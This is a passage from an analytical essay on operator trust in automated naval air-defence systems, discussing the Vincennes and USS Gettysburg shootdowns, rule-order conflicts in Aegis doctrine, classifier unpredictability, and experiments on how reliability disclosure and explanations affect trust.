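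The IFF equipment could mislead its operator even more. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, his console began to accept replies from that area. The area did not move with the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The Mode II reply could therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas when the airliner was already well away from the airport.

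Display design explains the IFF error well but is a weaker explanation for the false reports of a descent. The petty officer who made them had the correct, rising altitude on his console, and the altitudes that reached Rogers were right until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Fogarty suggests that the petty officer may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out only the range, which others took for altitude.

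Two Navy medical specialists offered a different explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the information to fit that belief. Memory added to the confusion afterwards. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

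The crew's mistakes at the consoles suggest that training mattered too. One operator pressed the button to request a fire-control radar more than 20 times, but the system rejected the requests because the air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. His only training for the post had been on the job. These mistakes also show that the ship was not firing automatically, since several people had to act before it could launch a missile.

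Crowe recommended studying ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Such a display would have given Rogers and his adviser a quick way to check what they were hearing. An experiment could measure how much it helps. Some crews would face a simulated flight with the new display, and others would face the same flight without it. Half of each group would hear an early, false report of a fighter. If the display eliminated false reports of a descent, poor design would be the better explanation for them. If crews made those reports after the false alarm with either display, expectation would be the better explanation.

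### The Red Sea and USS Gettysburg

From late 2023, the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fired drones, anti-ship cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at American warships in the Red Sea. Aegis was built to stop this kind of attack. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in sustained combat by December 2025, according to a Navy officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

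Little is public about how often these crews let Aegis identify tracks or fire automatically, but more is known about the system's faults. The same officer said the Navy had found several problems in the Aegis software that posed some risk to crews in combat. One of them, in how Aegis worked with IFF, affected more than one ship.

That fault contributed to the loss of a Navy F/A-18 on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group, which had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had just carried out its first strikes in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

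Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the carrier to land. Gettysburg's crew mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18 that was coming in to land. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

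The Navy's investigation found trouble almost everywhere it looked:

- Gettysburg's IFF had failed several times during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the data link over which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
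- The radar aircraft overhead also had problems with its radar.
- Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped to plan that day's strikes.
- Members of the crew did not follow procedures, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that, given all the information available to him, his decision to shoot was wrong and "neither responsible nor prudent". He had lost situational awareness, and the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the night's mistakes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials acknowledged the heavy pressure on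 the group during the deployment but said the incident was preventable.

The failures on Vincennes and Gettysburg were nearly opposite. The Vincennes crew did not use good data that Aegis had, while the Gettysburg crew did not know that important data were missing or wrong. Advice to trust the system more might have helped the Vincennes crew, but it would not have helped the Gettysburg crew identify which instruments had failed.

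A version of the Patriot calculation shows why it matters so much to know that the IFF is down. Suppose there are *r* friendly aircraft near the ship for every enemy missile, a friendly aircraft fails to answer an IFF query with probability *q*, and missiles never answer. The chance that a silent track is a missile is then

1 / (1 + *rq*).

With ten friendly aircraft for every missile and a working IFF that misses one friendly aircraft in 100, the chance that a silent contact is a missile is 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. If the ship's IFF has failed completely, no friendly aircraft answers, so *q* becomes 1 and the chance falls to 1/11, or 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, and a real crew would also have the contact's speed, height and flight path to judge by. But they show that the manual's advice to treat a silent contact as an enemy when time is short can be disastrous if the IFF has failed,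 even if it is sensible when the IFF works.

General scepticism about IFF is therefore not enough. Several of Gettysburg's sailors told investigators that the equipment often failed, but the people on duty needed to know that it had failed that night.

### Did combat change the crews' trust?

No published evidence measures it, and accounts of Gettysburg do not give the ship's engagement mode. The investigators' focus on the captain's "decision to shoot" suggests that a person authorised the launch, as one did on Vincennes.

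If so, Navy captains kept control of firing on both occasions, although their crews were in combat. Montgomery's interviewees expected a captain to switch to automatic mode in mortal danger. The two cases are weak evidence against them, because the captains may not have thought their ships were in that much danger, and other ships in the Red Sea may have used automatic mode without an accident to draw attention to it.

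Combat could also have raised a crew's trust in some parts of the system and lowered it in others. A crew that had watched Aegis guide missiles to a dozen drones had good reason to trust its radar and missiles more. If the system's IFF had failed during the same weeks, the crew had equally good reason to trust its identifications less. A single question about trust in Aegis as a whole could miss both changes.

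Admiral Jim Kilby, then the Navy's second most senior officer, promised at a conference in January 2025 to apply the lessons of the shooting, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By December, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. The repairs should make the system more trustworthy, but crews' trust in it will depend on whether they learn what was wrong and see that it now works.

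## Predictability

Predictability, the first of Montgomery's four factors, is how well an operator can foresee what the system will do. Montgomery measures it by how often an action has the expected result and treats it as a combination of reliability and confidence. Keeping these ideas separate is more useful.

Reliability is how often the system does its job. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast never shows the right time, but its owner can predict the error and correct for it. Determinism means that the same input always produces the same output. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but few people can predict what it will show for the square root of 7,213. Familiarity is how much experience the operator has with the system. It usually helps her predict what the system will do, but it can make her overconfident about situations she has never seen.

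A predictable system can be more useful than a more reliable one. Suppose one system identifies 90 per cent of tracks correctly and its errors follow no visible pattern. Another identifies only 80 per cent correctly, but all its errors are among the fifth of tracks nearest the coast. An operator has time to check a fifth of the tracks by hand, and she identifies 95 per cent of those correctly. With the first system she has to pick tracks at random, so the final accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 95 = 91 per cent. With the second she checks the coastal tracks, and the final accuracy is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 = 99 per cent.

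*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats this kind of forecast as a separate problem from the system's own task. The system identifies the track, and someone else predicts whether the identification will be valid. Sometimes a simple clue, such as how foggy it is, helps a lot with that prediction.

### Consistency and foresight

A system can also behave consistently without its operator being able to foresee what it will do. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks what it means to call military AI predictable and how much predictability each use requires. An engineer can check a system's consistency by repeating a test, but a commander needs to know what it will do during an operation off a particular coast, where the traffic, weather and enemy may differ from those in the test.

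*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability from the commander's point of view, as whether people can foresee an outcome when they deploy the system, rather than whether the outcome follows logically from how the system works. Even a system without errors can therefore be unpredictable, because it can produce a formally correct result that nobody foresaw or wanted.

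The user may also not know what the system will encounter. In a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) argued that the consequences of using such weapons are unpredictable because the user is not certain which specific target they will attack or when. A captain who switches Aegis to automatic mode may know every rule it follows without knowing which aircraft will fly past in the next hour.

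### How fixed rules can surprise a crew

Predictability already concerned the engineers who developed Aegis in the 1980s. According to Montgomery, the Naval Sea Systems Command set up a Doctrine Working Group, which wanted to standardise doctrine statements mainly to get a "predictable, desired response". Montgomery quotes John Gersh, who wrote in the Naval Engineers Journal in 1987 that both the ship's crew and the commanders of the wider force must be able to predict how the system will respond to a tactical situation. Gersh also warned that doctrine statements can interact in complicated ways. For example, one statement may assign an identity, and the decision to engage under another may depend on that identity.

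Three invented statements show how this can happen:

- Threat rule: if a track is flying towards the ship at more than 400 knots and does not answer IFF, label it hostile.
- Lane rule: if a track is in the lane that the carrier's aircraft use to come home, label it friendly.
- Firing rule: if a track has a hostile label and is within 20 miles, fire.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Suppose the system is in automatic mode and repeatedly checks the rules one at a time in a fixed order. Each new label replaces the old one. A Navy jet with a broken transponder is 15 miles away, flying home in the lane at 450 knots, and has no label yet.

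| Order of the rules | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, lane, firing | The hostile label gives way to a friendly one before the firing rule runs | Never fires |
| Threat, firing, lane | The firing rule runs while the label is hostile | Fires on the first pass |
| Lane, threat, firing | The hostile label replaces the friendly one just before the firing rule runs | Fires on the first pass |
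| Lane, firing, threat | The label is friendly whenever the firing rule runs, but hostile at the end of each pass | Never fires |
| Firing, lane, threat | The jet has no label at first, but ends the pass with a hostile one | Fires on the second pass |
| Firing, threat, lane | The jet has no label at first, and ends every pass with a friendly one | Never fires |

The system is deterministic in all six cases, and it shoots down the jet in three of them. A crew that knew the rules but not their order could not predict whether the system would shoot.

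The order "threat, lane, firing" protects the jet only while it stays in the lane. If the pilot cuts a corner and leaves the lane for a few seconds, the system still labels the jet hostile and fires.

Aegis presumably handles conflicts more carefully than this. Gersh mentions internal logic for resolving conflicts and setting priorities, but he lists that logic, along with the timing of comparisons, among the details that can produce unexpected results.

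The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of doctrine statements. In a reply to Gersh, Michael Lindemann of the Naval Surface Weapons Center noted that a ship could have as many as 75 statements. These form 2,775 pairs (75 × 74 / 2) and 67,525 groups of three that could interact. Most of these interactions are harmless, since a statement about submarines and a statement about aircraft never apply to the same track. But if only one pair in a hundred could conflict, the crew would still need to know about roughly 28 possible conflicts.

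With fixed rules, engineers can at least search for such conflicts before the ship sails. A program can look for tracks that meet the conditions of two contradictory rules, and the crew can run simulated attacks to test the whole set. But fixing one conflict may create another problem. If a friendly label always overrides a hostile one, the jet is safe whatever order the rules run in, except "threat, firing, lane", in which the system fires before the lane rule has run. The same override also protects an enemy missile that flies down the lane.

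Montgomery suspects that many commanders do not fully understand how Aegis prioritizes several incoming tracks, because crews have little first-hand experience with such attacks. She offers no survey of commanders to support this, and some crews have since gained that experience in the Red Sea.

### What machine learning adds

Montgomery contrasts the deterministic logic of older systems with future AI that may respond to war in random ways. A more important difference is whether people can list in advance all the conditions that would change a system's output. Nobody can do this for a trained image classifier, which makes it hard to predict even though it normally gives the same label to the same image every time, unless someone retrains it.

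An automated weapon is hardest to predict when conditions differ from its training data. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* reports Holland Michel's example of a speck of dust on a sensor, which in a particular light might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one. A weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms would also be less reliable against Chinese ones. A crew could foresee the problem with uniforms if it knew what was in the training data, but even then it would have little chance of foreseeing the problem with dust.

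Self-driving cars have driven a great deal on public roads, but their engineers still cannot say exactly when the cars will brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the largest category of self-driving car crashes involves possible false detections of this kind, in which the car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it. Other vehicles rear-end the self-driving car in 50 per cent of its crashes, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a car that avoided most other kinds of crash would also have a high share of rear-end ones. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though there is some evidence that shadows do, and low sun may contribute.

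Updates can also surprise operators. Suppose the old version of a classifier misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test images and the new version misclassifies 100. The new version is better, but if the two sets of errors do not overlap, it gets 100 images wrong that the old version got right. An operator who had learned from experience where the old version failed would now be checking the wrong cases. Changing a doctrine statement can also have side effects, but the crew at least knows which statement it changed.

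An enemy may also cause errors on purpose. Soldiers camouflage themselves, whereas pedestrians, as Law in Action points out, have no reason to fool a self-driving car. Suppose one disguise in a thousand fools a classifier. Testing it on randomly chosen disguises would give an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, but an enemy who discovered a disguise that worked could use it every time.

In 2021, UNIDIR quoted Holland Michel's description of the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Many individual failures are unforeseeable, but not all. A commander can foresee that unfamiliar uniforms and low sun will cause failures without knowing which soldier or shadow will cause one.

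### What testing can promise

The US Department of Defense has tried to make autonomous weapons predictable through testing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) analyses the department's 2012 directive on these weapons, which called for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. The paper describes the resulting trust in a weapon's performance as a form of indirect control, in contrast to direct control such as the power to override the weapon.

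The directive also called for a weapon to ask for further input or stop if it cannot complete an engagement as its operators intend. That safeguard works only if the weapon can detect the problem. It would not have helped with the false tracks of 2003, because Patriot's computers classified them as real missiles.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system of fixed rules will never fire at a track labeled friendly, whatever the input, but they can't prove that the label is correct. They usually have to rely on samples to test a learned classifier, so a test shows only how often the system failed under the conditions the testers chose. Ten conditions, such as the weather and the height of the target, with four settings each make 1,048,576 combinations. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that failures are rare in even one combination would take many trials.

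According to Montgomery, Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told the author Paul Scharre that he worried most about whether testers could quantify their trust in autonomous systems. He thought commanders would never deploy the systems without that trust.

BABL AI's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) recommends testing weapons throughout their service and introducing them gradually within clearly defined operating limits. This is sensible because nobody then has to rely on results from the Persian Gulf in summer to predict how a weapon will perform in the Baltic in winter. But the crew must be able to tell when the weapon is outside those limits. They can easily check the ship's position, but may find it harder to detect dust on a sensor or an unfamiliar enemy decoy.

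### Do foreseeable faults cost less trust?

A fault that follows a pattern ought to damage trust less than one that occurs at random. If a radar shows false tracks only in heavy rain, an operator who sees another one in heavy rain learns nothing new about how the radar works in clear weather. If the false tracks appear at random, each one is a reason to doubt the radar in all conditions.

The pasteurisation experiments broadly fit this reasoning. Lee and See's review describes results in which a small fault with unpredictable effects could reduce trust at least as much as a large but constant one. Operators can learn to correct for a pump that always runs 10 per cent too fast much more easily than for one that runs sometimes too fast and sometimes too slow, even if the erratic pump's average error is smaller.

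The cause of an error may matter as well as its pattern. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow. They received automated forecasts that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, with or without the raw data. The errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather in one experiment (208 participants) and from the algorithm's miscalculations in the other (163). This resembles the difference between a radar that struggles with a stormy sea and one with a bug in its software. But because each experiment tested only one cause, other differences between the two groups could affect the comparison, and neither cause is the same as a regular fault.

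### False alarms and misses

Designers of warning systems usually prefer false alarms to missed dangers, so they make the systems very sensitive. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the result as a "cry wolf" problem. Most alarms turn out to be false, so people trust the system less and respond to it more slowly or less often.

An operator who has seen many false alarms may ignore the next alert, while one who has seen many misses may stay vigilant even when there is no alert. Operators can also fail to notice misses, so misses may reduce trust less than they should.

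Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) compared the two errors while keeping overall accuracy constant in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It classified 83 of 100 images correctly at both settings.

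| Setting of the aid | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 81% |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 82% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the settings. The paper's conclusion says at one point that false alarms reduced trust among people who did not know the rate, but its statistics do not show this.

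Participants who were told the false alarm rate before each block of images trusted the aid more than those who were not. The informed group was also about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily at the setting where the aid did too. Because both groups used the same aid, this supports a link between predictability and trust. However, the information did not make people significantly better at finding mines. After practice, participants working without the aid were right 84 per cent of the time, so it is not obvious that participants should have trusted the aid more.

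The instructions may also have been misleading. In the printed script, people using the setting with more false alarms would have heard that the aid might detect fewer mines, although it detected more. Unless this is a printing error, wrong information was enough to raise trust.

The finding that false alarms did no special harm may not apply to weapons. Participants received no feedback during the main task, so they often could not tell a false alarm from a real mine. Mines were also very common. If only one image in a hundred had contained a mine, about 94 of every 100 alerts would have been false at one setting and 96 at the other. A crew that investigated each alert would soon notice that most were false.

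When an aid performs badly, its overall accuracy may matter more than the type of error it makes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time can be worse than having no aid. It adds that people often expect automation to be perfect and, once it errs, underestimate its reliability.

### Does trust require predictability?

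Whether trusting an automated weapon system requires believing it is predictable depends partly on what "trust" means. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, cites a definition of trust in automation as confidence, based on past interactions, that the automation will act as one expects and to one's benefit. Under that definition, trust includes a belief in predictability, so no experiment could find trust without it.

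The claim can be tested under Lee and See's definition of trust, and it is probably false. People in Muir and Moray's experiments seemed to trust the machine on faith at first, and only later because it was predictable. The air force veteran who trusted things because he was told to also did not need to predict them.

Calibrated trust plausibly requires predictability, because an operator who cannot tell when a system will be wrong cannot adjust their trust accordingly. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, argues that people lose both predictability and human control if they do not understand the system well enough.

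People trust colleagues whom they cannot predict in detail. A pilot trusts her wingman, in what Roff and Danks would call the "thick" sense, without knowing which way he will turn. But she can predict what matters most to her, such as that he will warn her of a missile and won't shoot at her. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a strong program cannot predict its next move but can safely predict that she will lose.

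This reply shows that predictability can concern results or limits instead of individual actions, but not that autonomous weapons are predictable in that way. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a weapon may meet situations that its designers never considered. A weapon's errors can also spread further than a colleague's. If 50 ships run the same software, a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas 50 wingmen are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day.

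Another objection is that an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. An enemy who knows the three rules above can send a missile through the return lane, or fly it at 390 knots to stay below the speed threshold. The enemy can also send a cheap drone that meets the firing conditions to make the ship waste a missile.

If a crew keeps its rules secret and changes them often, the weapon stays predictable to the crew but not to the enemy. The crew can also make some choices at random. Suppose a ship can guard only one of two approaches. If it always guards the northern one, the enemy will come from the south. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it will guard the right approach half the time, whatever the enemy does. The crew can accept that uncertainty because it affects only which approach the ship guards, not what it may fire at.

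Keeping a weapon's rules secret makes it harder for people outside the crew to predict what it will do. Gersh wanted the commanders of the wider force to be able to predict it, and friendly pilots need to know which lane is safe. But the more people know the rules, the more likely the enemy is to learn them. With a learned system, secrecy may not be enough to stop the enemy from predicting the weapon. An enemy who captured a copy could try thousands of disguises on it, and might become better at predicting its mistakes than the crew that relies on it.

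## Knowability: what operators understand and can find out

An operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do may still be able to find out by looking up a rule, querying a track or asking a technician. This is knowability, the second of Montgomery's factors. She discusses it as "knowledge and transparency", which covers several things.

Suppose an Aegis console labels a track as hostile. The system is transparent if the operator can see the data behind the label, such as the track's speed and the missing IFF reply. It is explainable if it can give her a reason, such as that the track matched the rule for fast aircraft flying towards the ship without replying to IFF. It is traceable if engineers can later reconstruct which rule applied and when, which matters most in inquiries. The operator's own understanding is what she would still know without the console.

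Knowability also depends on how much time the operator has. The Patriot operators of 2003 needed to press only one key to see how fast their target was flying, but they had no time to press it. A crew in port can learn almost anything about its weapon that is in the manuals or known to the manufacturer's engineers, but with half a minute left it can learn only what a few keystrokes will bring up.

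### Seventy-five readable rules

Aegis is about as transparent as software gets, because the crew writes its doctrine statements as plain if-then rules and can read them back at any time. But in his 1987 reply to Gersh, Lindemann argued that "complexity inhibits understanding". In a passage that Montgomery quotes, he wrote that with up to 75 statements, a commander has no simple way to understand the active set as a whole, and so no clear idea of what it might do. Each rule is easy to read, but it is hard to work out what the rules do together, as with the three rules that led to a returning jet being shot down when they were in some orders but not in others.

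Lindemann was giving an engineer's judgement, not the result of a test on commanders. The doubts Montgomery's interviewees expressed 32 years later partly support his view.

A commander may not need to understand the whole set, though, if she can ask the system questions. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a convoy with some driverless trucks. He needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle, so the designers should let him ask "what if" questions and get answers in his own language. An Aegis officer could likewise enter an imaginary airliner that is climbing slowly and silent on the military frequencies, and see how the system labels it. This would give her much of what Lindemann thought she lacked, without her having to hold 75 rules in her head. But she has to think of the right question, and a crew that tries out airliners and sea-skimming missiles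 won't learn how the system would label a Navy jet with a broken transponder that cuts a corner on its way home.

Systems that use machine learning have a different weakness. Engineers can store a neural network and its inputs, run it again and get the same label, so in one sense its output is fully traceable. But they usually cannot tell from the network's millions of numbers why it produced that label. People can give an account of their decisions, but investigators cannot rerun them. The petty officer on Vincennes who reported that the airliner was descending, for example, could only tell investigators what he remembered.

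C2COE (2025), a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, says some models are so complex that their creators struggle to explain the models' decisions, which makes the results hard to understand or trust. Understanding and trust should be treated separately, because experiments show that a little information about a machine can change people's trust in it without much improving their understanding of it.

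### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

At first the students trusted the aid. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might make them. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when that trust was unwarranted.

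Suppose the explanation for the aid's errors is that tree shadows can look like a person. An aid could make mistakes for this reason whether it is right 90 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. The explanation makes each error seem less alarming but doesn't show how many errors to expect. The explanation would help the students rely on the aid correctly only if they checked the shadowy slides themselves and accepted the aid's answer on the rest.

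Making a weapon more knowable may increase its crew's trust without making the weapon more reliable. If Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait had been able to give the Patriot battalion a convincing explanation of the system's false tracks, the soldiers might have felt better about the system even as the false tracks continued.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Another approach is to tell people how often the aid is right. Canadian researchers tried this with devices that help foot soldiers tell friends from enemies. The devices work like IFF. If a query gets no answer, they report "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

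The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the ratio of friends to enemies nearby, as it does for silent aircraft near a ship. If a quarter of friendly transponders fail to answer, 80 per cent of unknowns are enemies when there is one friend for every enemy, but only 50 per cent when there are four friends for every enemy.

Suppose the soldier then glimpses a uniform that he is twice as likely to see on a friend as on an enemy. In the first case, the odds that the person is an enemy fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the person is still probably an enemy. In the second, they fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so the person is probably a friend. The soldier should reach opposite conclusions in the two cases, even though he has the same device and sees the same thing. He therefore needs to know how reliable an "unknown" is, and a single figure printed on the device would be right for only one mix of friends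 and enemies.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). People in a combat simulation used an aid whose "unknown" reply was more reliable in some conditions than in others, and only some of them were told how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Trust in the aid correlated with both belief in its reliability and reliance on it, but belief and reliance did not correlate directly with each other. Disclosing an aid's reliability may therefore have to change people's trust before it changes their reliance, though correlations cannot prove this.

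Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments from the Canadian programme. Participants' trust was not necessarily well calibrated, but it still guided their use of the aid. In the third experiment, participants' sensitivity (their ability to tell friends from enemies) increased when the aid showed its reliability as a graphic that degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the main display than when it was separate.

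The gain in sensitivity is important because disclosure could easily have changed only people's willingness to shoot. Soldiers who only become more reluctant to shoot will kill fewer people on their own side but let more enemies go, whereas greater sensitivity can reduce both errors.

Disclosure does not always bring this benefit. When Knocton and colleagues told people the false alarm rate of their mine-hunting aid, trust rose but accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because a rate announced before a block of images is easy to forget and hard to apply to any particular image, whereas the Canadian display put the information where participants were already looking. That is only a guess, since the tasks also differed in many other ways.

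Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, used a task closer to the work of a command post. Each of 60 teams had one human operator and two software agents, and had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. The researchers were interested in automation whose failures are mostly systematic, so operators can learn about them. Knowing the agents' reliability significantly affected how operators corrected bad recommendations and how well the teams performed.

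Teams with experienced operators also accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations. An hour is too short to become experienced with a particular piece of software, so their advantage probably came from knowing the job. Someone who knows what a sensible response to a threat looks like can reject a bad recommendation without knowing how the software produced it. This is a reason to protect crews' skill at identifying tracks, even if designers make the software easier to understand.

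### Explanations written by AI

Newer AI systems can give reasons for their answers in ordinary language, but people who can read the reasons may still miss flaws in them. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of AI-written explanations, found that people often judged the explanations by whether they agreed with the conclusion, and kept relying on the system even when its reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but did not reduce their reliance on the system. The participants were judging moral scenarios. A weapon crew facing an incoming missile would have less time to look for flaws, though its training might make it more suspicious.

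In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explanations can help operators much. Software used to explain a model can be as opaque as the model itself, and an operator who does not trust the system has little reason to trust its explanations. Wood also suggests that a system that explains everything will sometimes give an explanation its user can see is wrong, which may do more damage than giving none. But he accepts that explanations could help someone who already knows the system well, provided that they do not make her less able to sense when something is wrong. He thinks only research on real teams can settle which effect is stronger.

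An explanation is most useful when the operator can check it against something else. If the system reports "hostile because it is flying at 450 knots towards the ship and has not answered IFF", she can check the speed, course and IFF response on other instruments. She has nothing to check if it reports "hostile because it resembles earlier missile tracks". Length also matters, because reading a 40-word explanation at 240 words a minute takes ten seconds, a third of the 30 seconds that an Aegis or Patriot crew may have.

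### Can people trust what they do not understand?

People often trust systems without understanding them, so Montgomery's claim that "Humans have a hard time trusting things they don't understand" is mostly wrong as a description of how people behave. Dzindolet's students trusted their aid before anyone had explained anything about it. Patriot crews trusted a system whose false tracks even the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce, and some of the British personnel whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed trusted equipment because someone had told them to.

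A better version of the claim is that people cannot trust such systems *appropriately*. Konaev and colleagues take a similar view, treating technical improvements such as transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust.

Wood argues that trust does not require transparency. He draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that when people call someone trustworthy they may mean reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. An opaque weapon is capable if it always does its task in tests, and reliable if it keeps doing so under many different conditions. If it holds back whenever a target is unclear, Wood thinks people could reasonably call it ethical too, though applying the word to a machine is somewhat awkward. Sincerity seems to be the only one of the four qualities it cannot have. He also points out that we trust other people in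 all four senses without being able to see into their minds.

Wood is right when conditions resemble those in the tests. A crew that knows a classifier was correct in 990 of 1,000 cases off a particular coast can trust it to that degree off the same coast, even if no one knows how it works.

A good test score can mislead operators when conditions change. Suppose that every friendly vehicle in a classifier's training photographs was parked on an airbase, and the classifier has learned to label vehicles on tarmac as friendly. It might do very well in tests that use similar photographs. If the enemy then captured an airfield, operators who understood what the classifier had learned would know not to use it, but those who had only the test score would have no warning that it could label enemy vehicles as friendly.

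The comparison with people also helps Wood less than it seems to, because soldiers have an inside knowledge of other people that nobody has of an image classifier. They cannot read a sentry's mind, but they know a great deal about how sentries work because they are human themselves. They can guess that a sentry will miss things after 20 hours awake, even if they have never tested him in that state.

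Operators can trust a weapon without understanding it, and their trust can even be calibrated as long as the weapon stays within conditions in which people have tested it. Understanding becomes important when they must judge whether a new situation is enough like the old ones for the weapon's record to apply. War produces many new situations, so Konaev and colleagues' claim is reasonable for weapons, though it is too strong as a general rule.

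### Humans as handlers

If opaque weapons are coming anyway, operators need some other way to learn where they fail. Wood proposes treating the operator as a handler, like the soldier who works with a combat assault dog. Roff and Danks had already suggested handlers for autonomous weapons, but Wood extends the idea to the system's whole life and puts most emphasis on a stage that operators normally never see.

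1. During design, engineers can choose features that make the system easier for its handler to understand, though he considers this less important than familiarity.
2. The handler is present while engineers train the system. She learns what data it is trained on, sees the mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them, and actively tries to trick or "break" it.
3. In the field, the handler decides whether conditions are suitable for using the system, and halts a strike if they are not.
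4. Afterwards, she helps technicians to find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining.

Wood illustrates why training matters with two Labradors, a hunting retriever and a guide dog. Both fetch an object on command, but the retriever bolts after it while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. Someone who had only read that both dogs could fetch would miss this difference. Similarly, he argues, a pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves that way. He concedes in a footnote that this trust does not translate directly into better predictions, which also require some technical knowledge. This concession is awkward for his argument because a weapon's handler is supposed to predict its mistakes.

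The second step is the strongest part of the proposal. In training, someone knows the right answer to every case, so the handler gets feedback that a crew in combat often lacks. Trying to break the system is also much quicker than waiting for it to fail. A handler who suspects that shadows cause errors can test the system on cases with shadows. If she only watched random cases, by the 3/*n* rule she would need to see about 300,000 to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases. At 100 cases a day, that would take more than eight years.

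Wood acknowledges several weak points. Networked weapons can spread the same error across many platforms, whereas a dog's mistake involves only that dog. An AI's mistake is also more likely than a dog's to indicate a larger fault, such as bad or poisoned data. Novel environments remain a problem, and he expects a good handler to know that she cannot be sure how the system will behave in them.

Handlers may also become too attached. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests pairing the handler with the software instead of the machine that carries it, so that she still has her partner if the machine is lost. He admits that balancing bonding and detachment will remain a problem.

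The proposal also relies heavily on "gut feelings", which Wood thinks would give handlers a fast check on the system when there is no time for a slower one. A dog handler's instincts depend on cues such as the dog's posture, breathing and refusal to go forward. Wood recognises that an AI's handler would need different cues but does not identify them, and there may not be any. A classifier shown an unfamiliar decoy can produce the same label and confidence score as usual. The handler would then have to notice that similar weather or a similar target has caused trouble before.

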